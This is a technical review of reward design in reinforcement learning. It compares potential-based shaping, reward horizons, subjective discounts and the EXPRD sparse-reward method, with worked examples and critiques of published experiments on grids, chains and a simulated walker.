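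k(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ)) − kV*(s₀).

The expression in brackets is the path's value in the original task if the agent acts optimally afterward. The last term is the same for all paths from s₀. An agent that compares paths of any length, even a single step, therefore ranks the first actions correctly on average, and the reward horizon is one.

Laud's suggestion that a larger k makes the estimates faster or more accurate is true only if the tolerance ε stays fixed while the rewards grow. The noise grows by the same factor k, and the variance-mean ratio doesn't change. In Laud's formula, the number of samples is proportional to the square of the ratio of the largest reward to ε, so reaching the same accuracy in the original task takes as many samples as before.

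Laud computes the opportunity value from the next state the agent reaches, whereas Devidze averages over all possible next states. The two are identical in a deterministic task, but in a random one the sampled version is noisy. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The sampled reward then has a standard deviation of 0.36. If the gap between this action and an equally noisy one is 0.05, a learner that averages immediate rewards needs about 415 samples of each to tell them apart. With the averaged version, it needs one sample of each. However, averaging requires the transition probabilities in addition to the state values, which are all the sampled version needs.

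### The subjective discount

Sowerby and colleagues' subjective discount measures how early the advantage shows by how far the discount factor can fall before the target policy stops being optimal. Suppose one action pays 0.5 at once and ends the episode, while the target action leads to a reward of 1 two steps later. The target action is worth γ², which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above about 0.71. The subjective discount is therefore about 0.71, and an agent with a lower discount factor takes the 0.5. The definition requires the target policy to be optimal across the whole range from the subjective discount to the objective discount, because the optimal policy can change more than once as the discount factor rises.

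When no earlier reward competes with the later one, however, the subjective discount doesn't depend on the delay. In a corridor with a single reward at the goal, moving toward the goal is the best action for every discount factor above zero, even if the goal is a thousand steps away. The reward horizon, by contrast, is as long as the corridor.

The subjective discount is sensitive to delay in practice because the gap must also be at least 0.01. Sowerby and colleagues report a subjective discount of 0.9249 for the step cost in a chain of 60 cells. The gap in the end cell of this chain is γ^59, which equals 0.01 at that discount factor. With a threshold of 0.001, the subjective discount would be 0.89. For the goal reward, the gap is γ^59(1 − γ), which stays below 0.0063 whatever the discount factor, so the goal reward has no subjective discount under this rule. The subjective discount therefore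 depends on the size of the gap and the chosen threshold as well as the delay.

An optimal-advantage reward has the lowest possible subjective discount, zero. Sowerby and colleagues can't use one directly because they consider only rewards that depend on the state. All actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, so the gap at h = 0 is always zero and some lookahead is unavoidable. They also limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, and the advantage of −1.71 in the corridor falls outside it. Dividing all rewards by 1.71 would bring it inside, but would also shrink the smallest gap from 0.81 to 0.47.

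### Planning with a shorter horizon

The distinction between two discount factors comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They studied planners that estimate the transition probabilities from limited data and then compute the best policy for the estimated task. One discount factor defines how good a policy really is, and the planner may use a lower one in its calculations. Planners often do this to save computation, but Jiang and colleagues showed that it can also produce better policies.

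The reason is that a low discount factor limits overfitting. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make a bad policy look best, but fewer policies can look best when the discount factor is low. For a fixed reward function, Jiang and colleagues count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. When the discount factor is zero, the only such policy is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state, provided there are no ties. The set of these policies never shrinks as the discount factor rises. In a task with 10 states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state.

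Their bound on the loss in any state has two parts. If γₑ is the discount factor that defines success, γ the planner's, n the number of samples of each action in each state and N the number of policies in the set, the loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

Rmax (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2SAN/δ) / 2n ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The part before the plus sign is a bias. It comes from planning for the wrong objective, and it disappears when γ reaches γₑ. The other part reflects the variance of the estimates, and it increases with γ but shrinks as data accumulate. In randomly generated tasks with γₑ = 0.99, Jiang and colleagues found the pattern they expected. As γ rose, the loss in the real task first fell and then rose again, and the best γ was higher when the planner had more data.

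Lefebvre and Durand (2025) point out in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that the bound is loose. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the factor in front of the square root by 100, but it raises the bias term from 0 to 90 times the largest reward. The most any policy can lose is 100 times that reward. Lefebvre and Durand define the bias relative to the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. This factor is closely related to the subjective discount, but it can range up to 1, not just up to the objective discount.

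A reward designer can remove the bias by choosing a reward for which the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from the subjective to the objective one. A planner that knows the task then loses nothing by using any of these discount factors, and a planner that has to estimate the task gets the lower variance without the bias. An optimal-advantage reward is the extreme case, because it makes all state values zero. Lefebvre and Durand take one bound on the bias from *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari. This bound is proportional to the largest difference in value between any two states, so it is zero for an optimal-advantage reward.

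However, the learner gets this benefit only if it uses the lower discount factor, and Sowerby and colleagues' Q-learners use the objective one. In the earlier example of value iteration with a gap of 0.05, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.5 would cut the number of sweeps from 131 to 7. A Q-learner that keeps the objective discount factor still applies it to the next state's value and the noise in that value, so it can benefit from a low subjective discount factor only indirectly. Early in training, its table may reflect mainly the nearby rewards. If those are enough to identify the best action, it can choose correctly before the distant rewards affect the table.

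The bias-variance argument also does not fit well with one of Sowerby and colleagues' own findings. Their Q-learners did best with rewards that had an intermediate subjective discount, and they suggest that the reason is regularization like that described by Jiang and colleagues. But in Jiang and colleagues' work a very low discount factor does harm because it introduces bias, and the same bias should not arise here because every reward made the target policy optimal at the objective discount. The action gap offers a simpler explanation, since Sowerby and colleagues had to stop it from shrinking to zero as they lowered the subjective discount.

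### The ideal reward requires the solution

A designer needs the optimal value of every state to compute the optimal-advantage reward. A designer who has those values and the transition probabilities has already solved the task. Laud accepts this objection and concludes that opportunity value has no direct use in any interesting application.

Devidze answers that the reward is meant for a teacher who knows the solution and wants to help someone else learn it. This isn't very convincing if the learner is a Q-table, because the teacher could copy the right values into it. It makes more sense if the learner is a person playing an educational game or practising in a training simulator, because the teacher can influence them only through feedback. Such learners also need rewards they can understand, so Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning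 Agents*, look for rewards that are sparse as well as informative. An optimal-advantage reward is not sparse, since it penalizes every suboptimal action in every state.

Laud's answer is to treat opportunity value as a model for rewards based on weaker knowledge. How accurate such knowledge has to be follows from the shaping formula. Suppose the designer's potential is V*(s) + e(s), where e(s) is an error. The expected immediate reward for action a is then

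Q*(s,a) − V*(s) + γ E[e(s′)] − e(s).

The error in the present state is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The best action still has the highest immediate reward unless the potential overrates another action's next states, relative to the best action's, by at least that other action's gap divided by γ. An error that is the same in all neighbouring states therefore doesn't change the ranking, and the larger the gap, the less accurate the potential needs to be. Even if the immediate rewards rank the actions wrongly, the optimal policy stays the same, as it does with any potential.

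Counting the steps to the goal gives a crude potential of this kind. In the corridor it undervalues A by 0.1, which raises the immediate gap there from 0.81 to 0.9. Laud also considers designers who know the exact values of only a few states, the subgoals, and give all other states the lowest value in the task. If the optimal policy usually reaches a subgoal on the nth step from a given state, an n-step search from that state still finds a nearly optimal first action.

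But an early gap can be misleading when the potential is this rough. In a corridor where the goal is fifty steps away, shaping the step cost with the number of steps to go gives an immediate reward of 4.9 for going right from the end cell and 4 for going left. The immediate gap is still 0.9, but if a greedy learner starts with a table of zeros and happens to go left first, the table will then have a positive entry for left and a zero for right, so the learner will go left again.

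## How is a reward with a large and early gap found?

A designer can treat the reward values as unknowns and search for the ones with the best gap, instead of guessing a potential. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for a textbook grid where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and each move slips sideways with probability 0.2. Only 5,000 of them (0.05%) made the target policy optimal, and the lowest subjective discounts found this way were around 0.55. A linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, lowered the subjective discount to almost zero.

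Their program maximizes the smallest gap in the task. EXPRD, the method of Devidze and colleagues, adds up the gaps at several horizons instead, and limits the number of states with a reward.

### A linear program for the smallest gap

Sowerby and colleagues describe every state by a list of features, such as being the goal or being an ordinary cell. The reward of state s is the sum of F(s,i)·R(i) over all features, where F(s,i) is the value of feature i in state s and R(i) is the reward for that feature. Some states have to share a reward unless there is one feature per state.

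The method relies on the *discounted feature expectation* D(s,i), which is how much of feature i an agent can expect to meet, with later encounters discounted, if it starts in s and follows the target policy π:

D(s,i) = F(s,i) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,π(s),s′)·D(s′,i),

where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. D_a(s,i) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and then follows the target policy. Sowerby and colleagues take these expectations from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which assumes that an expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features.

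The feature expectations don't depend on the reward, so the designer computes them only once for each discount factor. The value of the target policy in s is the sum over i of D(s,i)·R(i), and the value of action a is the sum over i of D_a(s,i)·R(i). Every gap is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.

In the three-cell corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, let c be the reward of an ordinary cell and g the reward of the goal. If an agent goes right from A, its discounted return is 1.9c + 0.81g. If it goes left first, its return is 2.71c + 0.729g. The gap in A is therefore 0.081g − 0.81c, and the same calculation gives a gap of 0.171g − 1.71c in B.

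The program uses the objective discount γ and a shorter discount d, which the designer fixes in advance. Writing D̃ for the feature expectations at the shorter discount, it chooses the rewards R(i) and a number δ to

maximize δ, subject to

Σ_i [D(s,i) − D_a(s,i)]·R(i) ≥ δ,

Σ_i [D̃(s,i) − D̃_a(s,i)]·R(i) ≥ δ,

−1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1,

for every feature i, every state s and every action a other than the target action. Without the limits on R(i), δ would have no maximum. The constraints compare the target policy only with agents that deviate once and then return to it. That is enough, because a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal.

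The corridor can be solved by hand. With the shorter discount set to 0.5, the gap in A at that discount is 0.125g − 0.25c. Every gap grows as g increases and shrinks as c increases, so the solution is g = 1 and c = −1. The gap in A is then 0.891 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.375 at 0.5. The program maximizes the smaller of these, so δ is 0.375.

If A and B can have different rewards, the best values are −1 in A, about 0.42 in B and 1 at the goal, and δ rises to 0.73. The reward in B is a compromise because raising it would help a short-sighted agent in A, which reaches B before the goal, but would also make the agent in B more willing to step back and visit B again.

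### The ancestor of the program

The program derives from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

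A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among the solutions, which also favours large gaps. They add up the gap between the best and second-best actions over all states and subtract a penalty, with weight λ, for the size of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of reading notes on their paper, reports their claim that the solution becomes zero above a critical λ, and recommends a value just below it.

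Maximizing the sum of the gaps can leave one of them small. With a separate reward for each cell, a discount factor of 0.9 and a small penalty, the sum is largest when A and B each have a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 1. The gap is then 1.881 in B but only 0.891 in A. Maximizing the smallest gap instead, at the same discount factor, gives B a reward of 0.1 and makes both gaps 0.99. The sum falls from 2.77 to 1.98, but the decision in A, which was the harder of the two, becomes slightly easier.

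Ng and Russell also have a different purpose. They want to recover a reward that could explain the behaviour they see, so being easy to learn doesn't make a reward more likely to be the right one. Sowerby and colleagues choose the behaviour themselves and can use any reward that produces it.

### Two discounts and the ones in between

Sowerby and colleagues solve the linear program for a range of fixed values of the shorter discount d, which gives one reward for each value. They fix d because the feature expectations contain its powers, so the program would not be linear if d were an unknown. They also require δ to be at least 0.01.

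This threshold changes what a low subjective discount means. The reward reported for the lava grid is about −0.02 per step, 0.61 at the goal and −1 in lava, with a subjective discount of effectively zero. But in the corner farthest from the goal, lava is four moves away and the goal is five, so the first four rewards are the same whatever the agent does. At a discount factor of 0.1, the action gap in that corner is below 0.0002. A subjective discount of effectively zero is therefore possible only if any positive gap counts.

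The program also checks less than the definition of the subjective discount demands, because it enforces the target policy at only two discount factors and not at those between them. Suppose the target action leads through cells with rewards of 0.25, 0 and 0.9, its rival leads through cells with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the episode then ends. The gap at discount factor d is

d·(0.25 − d + 0.9d²).

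The gap is 0.017 at d = 0.2 and 0.107 at d = 0.95, so the reward satisfies the program's constraints, including the threshold, at both values of d. But between about 0.38 and 0.73 the gap is negative, and the rival is the better action. The subjective discount of this reward is therefore at least 0.73, although the program would accept it with d = 0.2.

Sowerby and colleagues compute the subjective discount of a finished reward by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that could contain the answer. In this example, a search between 0 and 0.95 would start at 0.475, find the wrong policy there and continue upward to the correct answer. The search would miss a narrow range of discount factors where the policy is wrong if it tried no value in that range. A designer can reduce this risk by adding constraints at a few intermediate discount factors, since the program stays linear no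 matter how many are added.

### The sixty-cell chain

Sowerby and colleagues compare several rewards on their 60-cell chain with an objective discount of 0.95. The smallest gap is at the left end, 59 steps from the goal.

At a discount factor d, this gap is (1 − d)·d^59 for a reward of 1 at the goal and d^59 for a penalty of 1 per step. Gaps are linear in the reward, so combining the goal reward and the step penalty gives the sum, (2 − d)·d^59. At d = 0.95, the three gaps are 0.0024, 0.0485 and 0.0509.

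For any goal reward g and ordinary reward c, the gap is d^59·[(1 − d)g − c]. It grows as g rises and as c falls, so the program's solution is g = 1 and c = −1 whatever discount factors the designer chooses. The goal reward contributes little. At a discount factor of 0.95, changing c by 1 affects the gap as much as changing g by 20, and the limits cap g at 1.

With the threshold, the step cost has a subjective discount of about 0.925 and the goal reward has none. Combining the two lowers the subjective discount only to about 0.924. These differences come from the threshold, since without it all three rewards would make going right optimal at every discount factor above zero.

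The threshold also hides a difference between rewards that fail it. A reward of −0.1 in each ordinary cell and −1 at the goal has a gap of 0.0024 at a discount factor of 0.95, the same as the goal reward. Its gap is (d − 0.9)·d^59, which becomes negative when the discount factor d is below 0.9, because the agent then prefers receiving −0.1 forever to receiving −1 at the goal, whereas the goal reward's gap does not become negative. Under the rule with the threshold, neither reward has a subjective discount.

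### More features allow an earlier gap

With only two reward values to set, the program can do little to increase the gap on a long chain. Beyond 90 steps, even the combined reward has a gap below 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.95, so no solution meets the threshold. More features help because they allow the reward to vary along the chain.

Sowerby and colleagues place a subgoal on every third cell, which makes 19 subgoals before the goal. They first give every subgoal a reward of −0.7, with −1 in the other cells and 1 at the goal. They report a subjective discount of 0.9510 for this reward, which is odd because the definition only allows values up to the objective discount of 0.95.

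The gap in the third cell, the first subgoal, explains the number. If the agent steps back from there, it returns to the subgoal and receives the milder −0.7 a second time. At a discount factor of 0.95, the gap is only about 0.004, so the reward makes the target policy optimal but misses the threshold of 0.01. The gap reaches 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.951. With a subgoal reward of −0.68, an agent in that cell would do better to step back and forth than to head for the goal.

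When the program can set each subgoal's reward separately, it produces rewards that increase towards the goal, and the subjective discount falls to 0.8232. The discount falls further, to 0.2128, when every cell has its own reward.

| Reward on the chain | Smallest gap at 0.95 | Subjective discount with the 0.01 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | None |
| Cost of 1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
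| Both together | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| Both, with −0.7 at each subgoal | 0.0041 | 0.9510, above the objective discount |
| Program's own value for each subgoal | At least 0.01 | 0.8232 |
| Program's own value for each cell | At least 0.01 | 0.2128 |

We can roughly explain the last figure. The reward that the program found is negative in every cell before the goal. If such negative values also rise towards the goal, going right is best at every discount factor above zero, because turning back adds two rewards that are lower than all those ahead. Since the values must lie between −1 and 0, they can rise by only about 0.034 every two cells. At a low discount factor d, the gap in a typical cell is then about 0.034·d/(1 − d), which reaches 0.01 when d is about 0.22.

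The agent in a cell chooses between its left and right neighbours, which are two cells apart, so the reward doesn't have to rise at every cell. The program's solution is jagged. Sowerby and colleagues explain that this shape allows the largest increases from cell to cell within the permitted range. A reward like this needs a separate number for every cell, so it is hard for a person to read or check.

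### Scoring a reward at several horizons

Devidze and colleagues want sparse rewards, so EXPRD searches for a good reward that is zero in most states. The teacher already has a reward for the task, typically one that is nonzero only at the goal, and knows its optimal policies and action values. The teacher designs a new reward, which can depend on both the state and the action, and the learner trains on it.

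EXPRD measures how informative the new reward is by its h-step gaps. The teacher chooses a set of horizons, and the method then adds up

ℓ( h-step gap of action a in state s )

over these horizons, all states and all actions that are suboptimal in the original task. If the teacher supplies several optimal policies, it adds up the scores for each of them. The function ℓ can be any concave function that never decreases, so a larger gap never lowers the score, but each further increase adds no more than the one before.

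The main example is a hinge. If Δ(s,a) is the full gap between the best action and a in the original task, then

ℓ = −max(0, Δ(s,a) − h-step gap).

The hinge lowers a reward's score when its gap is smaller than the original gap but does not raise the score when its gap is larger, so the highest possible score is zero. The optimal-advantage reward achieves this score because its h-step gaps all equal the original gaps.

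In this example, the original task is the corridor with the goal reward, and the horizons are 0, 1 and 2. In A, the original gap is 0.081 and the h-step gaps are 0, 0 and 0.81, so A has two shortfalls of 0.081. The excess at h = 2 doesn't offset them. In B, the original gap is 0.171 and the h-step gaps are 0, 0.9 and 0.9, so B has one shortfall of 0.171. The shortfalls add up to 0.333, which makes the score −0.333.

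The step cost gets the same score as the goal reward for chains of any length and any choice of horizons. Its h-step gaps are zero at the same horizons as the goal reward's, and at all other horizons they are large enough to reach the cap. The criterion therefore can't explain why Q-learners that start from a table of zeros learn much faster from the step cost. In the linear program, by contrast, the step cost's gap on the 60-cell chain is 20 times as large as the goal reward's.

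The experiments used a slightly different formula, which Devidze gives in an appendix. It averages over states and horizons, and it caps the credit for every action at the smallest gap in the state. Within each state, it takes the maximum over the suboptimal actions, so it counts only the action that is easiest to rule out. This is a strange way to measure how well the reward identifies the best action. The optimization also requires concavity, and a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. A minimum would avoid both problems, so the maximum may be a mistake. Devidze also tried sums over the actions, as well as linear and exponential functions in place of the hinge, and reports that all of them produced effective rewards.

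### Keeping the target behaviour

A high score at short horizons doesn't prevent the agent from learning the wrong behaviour, so EXPRD also imposes two conditions. Condition C.1 is the Bellman equation for the action values Q of a chosen optimal policy π under the new reward R̂:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′)·Q(s′,π(s′)).

Condition C.2 requires, for every action a that is suboptimal in the original task,

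Q(s,π(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + Δ(s),

where Δ(s) is the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action in that state of the original task. The new reward may enlarge the full action gap but can't reduce it below this level. The rewards must also stay between −Rmax and Rmax.

According to Devidze and colleagues, these conditions guarantee that every policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal in the original task. This is true if each state has a single optimal action, but it can fail when actions tie. Suppose going up and going right are equally good in some cell of a grid, and the teacher supplies only the policy that goes right. C.2 then places no limit on the new reward for going up, because going up isn't suboptimal. A large bonus for going up could therefore satisfy both conditions and still make the agent keep returning to the cell to collect it.

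The teacher can avoid this by supplying all the optimal policies, which adds constraints, or by checking the finished reward. Devidze's experiments used one optimal policy and included such a check. In a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, none of the EXPRD rewards led to a suboptimal policy. A handmade reward with bonuses at five subgoals led to a suboptimal policy whose worst mistake lost 4.84, in a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 10.

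### Choosing which states to reward

The optimization has two levels. For a fixed set of subgoals, the method finds the highest-scoring reward that is zero outside the subgoals and the goal. Every h-step gap is a weighted sum of the rewards, like the full gap in the linear program, so this is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve efficiently. With the hinge, it can be written as another linear program with an extra unknown for each shortfall. The problem always has a solution because the original reward satisfies all the constraints.

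The harder part is choosing the subgoals. There are 1,712,304 ways to pick five of the 48 cells other than the goal in the four-room grid, and each would require its own optimization. EXPRD uses a greedy algorithm:

1. It starts with no subgoals.
2. It tries adding each remaining state in turn and computes the best reward for the enlarged set.
3. It keeps the state that raises the score most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up the number of subgoals that the teacher allows.

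For five subgoals, this takes 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230 optimizations. The teacher can also supply a function that rates sets of subgoals, such as one that gives doorways a high value, and EXPRD adds this rating to the score with a weight λ. If λ is zero, EXPRD chooses the subgoals by informativeness alone. As λ grows without limit, the teacher's ratings determine which states carry a reward, and EXPRD only sets the amounts.

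Devidze's results for the four-room grid show how the score changes with the number and position of the subgoals. The last column gives the smallest difference in value between the target action and a suboptimal one. This difference is negative if the reward makes a wrong action more valuable than the target action in any state.

| Reward in the four-room grid | States with a reward | Score | Smallest gap |
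|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal reward | 1 | −0.1557 | 0.0009 |
| Handmade, five subgoals | 6 | −0.1122 | −0.1645 |
| EXPRD, same five subgoals | 6 | −0.1070 | 0.0010 |
| EXPRD, three subgoals of its own | 4 | −0.0842 | 0.0009 |
| EXPRD, five subgoals of its own | 6 | −0.0709 | 0.0009 |
| EXPRD, no limit on subgoals | 49 | 0 | 1.5147 |
| Optimal-advantage reward | 49 | 0 | 0.0009 |

EXPRD scores better with three subgoals it selects itself than with the teacher's five, so where the rewards are placed matters a good deal. The last two rows have the same perfect score even though their smallest gaps differ by a factor of more than 1,600, because the hinge gives no extra credit for exceeding the original gap.

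### What the greedy guarantee assumes

A greedy choice can go wrong if two states are useful only together, since neither would look attractive on its own. Devidze and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can cost. It applies to a version of the score that also subtracts a penalty μ times the sum of the squared rewards. If f measures the improvement over the best reward that uses the goal alone, then

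f(greedy set) ≥ (1 − e^(−ρ))·f(best set), with ρ = κ·(m/M)·u²/(u² + v²).

The bound rests on several assumptions about the score:

- Its curvature has to lie between m and M for the sparse rewards that the algorithm compares. The score must therefore bend everywhere, but never sharply.
- Adding a reward in any state that the algorithm hasn't chosen must still change the score at a rate of at least u, while the combined rate for the chosen states is at most v.
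- There must be room to change the reward in an unchosen state a little without breaking the constraints. The number κ, which is at most 1, measures this room.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be weak. If κ = 1, M is ten times m, and u equals v, then ρ is 0.05, which guarantees only that the greedy set achieves at least about 5% of the best possible improvement.

The hinge does not meet the first assumption. Its slope jumps from 1 to 0 where the h-step gap reaches the original gap, so no finite M satisfies the assumption. The theorem could apply only to a smoothed version. The evidence that the greedy algorithm works with the hinge is therefore experimental.

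For large state spaces, Devidze and colleagues group similar states, run EXPRD on the smaller task and give all states in a group the same rewards. Their bound on the resulting loss is also loose. If the transition probabilities of states in the same group differ by up to 0.01 in total, the bound at a discount factor of 0.95 is 38 times the largest reward. An agent that received the largest reward at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 20 times that reward.

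### The smallest gap or a capped sum

The two methods prioritize different states. In the 60-cell chain, the linear program depends on the left end, where the gap is smallest. If the goal reward is the original task, that cell has little effect on EXPRD's hinge. It can lose at most its original gap of 0.0024 at any horizon, while the cell next to the goal can lose 0.093. A designer who wants the whole target policy has reason to prefer the smallest gap as the objective. If some mistakes barely matter to the task, the capped sum makes more sense because it gives little weight to actions that are almost as good as the best one.

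The two methods also differ in how they limit the weight of later rewards. EXPRD ignores all rewards after h steps, and a large h-step gap doesn't ensure that an agent planning only that far would choose well. The linear program keeps all later rewards but discounts them more heavily, and its constraints ensure that the target policy is optimal at that discount. But EXPRD can reward actions directly, so the difference between actions can show up at h = 0. The linear program can't do this because it rewards states.

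Both methods require the transition probabilities and an optimal action for every state. The linear program needs the target policy and a list of features, but not an original reward. EXPRD needs the original reward and its optimal action values, though Devidze and colleagues say that the teacher can adapt the conditions if the values are only approximate. Zhou and colleagues' later *Tiered Reward* avoids these requirements by using a family of rewards that doesn't depend on the environment. The designer only has to rank the states.

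Neither method uses information about the learner, so each produces the same reward for an untrained agent as for one that has already mastered half the task. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) address this limitation in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* by redesigning the reward as the learner's policy changes.

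## Do better-scoring rewards train learners faster?

Better-scoring rewards train learners faster in most published comparisons. Q-learners usually learned sooner when the difference between good and bad actions appeared within a few steps, but the size of the action gap predicts learning speed much less reliably. Devidze trained Q-learners on two rewards with the same smallest gap, and they needed 15 episodes with one and 20,570 with the other.

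### Delaying the advantage on a grid

Laud varied the reward horizon while keeping the action gap fixed. The agent has to cross a 100-by-100 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. Each move gives a reward of -1, the reward for reaching the goal is about 645, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the shortest path has a discounted return of roughly zero.

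To set the horizon to H, Laud shaped this reward with a potential that is accurate only at every Hth step. The potential equals the optimal state value at the goal and at cells whose distance from the start is a multiple of H. All the cells between two consecutive multiples share one low value. The agent therefore has to make at least H moves from the start before it receives an informative shaping reward. When H is 1, the potential equals the optimal state value at every cell, which gives the sampled version of the optimal-advantage reward.

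The learner used ε-greedy Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, a 10% chance of exploring, and initial Q-values between −1 and 1. Laud ran 100 trials for each learning curve and measured how many steps the current policy took to reach the goal, averaged over ten test episodes. Laud counted a learner as converged when three successive policies averaged below 300 steps. The shortest path takes 198 moves, but some moves slip, so even a very good policy needs about 250.

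Each increase in the horizon from 1 to 10 slowed learning. The learners converged after about 800,000 actions with a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million with a horizon of 34. With the longest possible horizon, 198, they did hardly better than without shaping. Between 12 and 34, the horizon grows 2.8 times and the training time 4.4 times. Training time therefore grows much more slowly than the bound for HORIZON_LEARN, which is exponential, and more slowly than the number of cells within reach, which increases 7.6 times by Laud's formula.

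Training time rises steeply up to a horizon of about 100 and more gently after that, and the learning curves for horizons of 100, 125 and 150 cross. Laud attributes the change in slope to the walls of the grid. According to Laud, reaching the informative cells is significantly more beneficial beyond 100, which partly makes up for the longer trip.

A simpler reason may be that the reward horizon reflects only the longer of the two stretches the agent has to cross without good information. With a horizon of 100 or more, only one diagonal of informative cells remains between the start and the goal, and moving it farther from the start brings it closer to the goal. The stretches are 100 and 98 moves long at a horizon of 100, and 150 and 48 moves long at a horizon of 150. The reward horizon therefore overstates how much harder the task becomes.

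The action gap can't explain any of these differences, because shaping doesn't change it. The smallest gap on this grid is zero under all of Laud's rewards, because the grid is symmetric about the line from the start to the goal, and going up and going right are equally good in the cells on that line. These ties did no harm because Laud measured steps to the goal, not agreement with a single target policy.

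However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the horizon. By Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values, shortening the horizon also makes the learner's initial value table more accurate. At a horizon of one, the true value of every state is zero, and Laud's tables started almost exactly at zero.

Laud also tried potentials that require less knowledge. One had exact values on diagonals 1, 4, 7 or 10 moves apart and a fixed value of −35 everywhere else. Another had subgoals only along the left and top walls, with values about ten times too large. Both made learning faster, especially when the subgoals were close together. Learners converged about as quickly with the inflated values as with the exact ones, which suggests that spacing mattered more than accuracy.

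In another experiment, the program built its own potential during training from the rule that moving up or right is good. Learners converged after about 800,000 actions, the same as with a horizon of 12. When the rule included only one direction, they needed about 3.5 million.

### What scaling the ideal reward does

Laud also tested the sampled optimal-advantage reward on this grid, multiplied by k = 1, 2 and 10, and made the task harder by drawing the initial entries from between −75 and 75. After 2 million actions, the learners at all three scales were within a few hundred steps of the best policy, and those with a larger k learned faster. Learners on the unshaped reward still needed more than 5,000 steps, and didn't get below that until about 19 million actions.

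The scale matters because the initial entries span a wide range. When k is 1, the correct entry for the best action is zero. By a rough calculation, the correct entry for a move directly away from the goal is about −1 near the start and −15 near the goal. The random initial entries, which go up to 75 in either direction, can be much larger than these differences, so the learner has to correct them before it can rank the actions.

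Multiplying all rewards and all initial table entries by the same positive number doesn't change an ε-greedy learner's choices. A learner with k = 10 and initial entries between −75 and 75 therefore behaves exactly like one with k = 1 and initial entries between −7.5 and 7.5. Laud's experiment shows the benefit of smaller initial errors, which a designer could get more directly by setting the initial entries to zero.

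### A walker with delayed feedback

Laud and DeJong tested the reward horizon on a simulated two-legged walker that had to walk as far as it could in an episode of about 30 actions. They used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and averaged ten runs for each condition. A shaping reward rated the walking motion. Laud's version for this kind of walker penalizes steps whose rocking and leg swing differ from target amplitudes.

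Laud and DeJong gave this feedback either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. A control group received no shaping reward. They measured how many episodes it took for the walker to average at least 11 metres.

| Shaping feedback | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

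The order is the one they predicted, and the effect is moderate. Making the feedback 15 times less frequent roughly tripled the training time.

But the longer intervals reduced the total shaping reward as well as delaying it, because Laud and DeJong gave the walker the average over each interval instead of the sum. In 30 actions, the walker received 30 shaping rewards with feedback after every action, but only six or two of similar size with the longer intervals. The weaker shaping reward might have slowed learning even without a delay. Giving the sum would have kept the total the same.

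They didn't measure the reward horizon directly either. They reasoned that the shaping function must be fairly accurate because it worked so well, and that the horizon must therefore match the interval. The walker is better evidence for the practical advice to give feedback promptly than for the formal definition of the horizon.

### Five thousand random rewards

Sowerby and colleagues tested a much larger set of rewards, using the textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell. They generated about 10 million random rewards, each giving every state its own value between −1 and 1, and kept the 5,000 that made the target policy optimal. Q-learners then trained on these rewards for 10,000 steps, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. The researchers counted correct actions, meaning steps at which the learner's preferred action matched the target policy.

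The number of correct actions varied widely, although all the rewards had the same optimal policy. Sowerby and colleagues plotted this number against the subjective discount and fitted a regression line. Rewards with a low subjective discount tended to be learned faster. Sowerby and colleagues describe the two measures as "not perfectly correlated" but call low subjective discounts "reliable estimators of fast learning". They don't give a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. With 1,000 runs, chance should account for little of the scatter around the line, so most of it must come from differences between rewards that the subjective discount doesn't capture.

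The regression also can't separate the effect of the subjective discount from that of the action gap. If a reward's subjective discount is just below the objective discount of 0.95, then at a slightly lower discount factor the target action in some state is no better than a rival. Action values change smoothly with the discount factor, so at 0.95 the target action can be only slightly better. The action gap is therefore small too, and either could explain slow learning.

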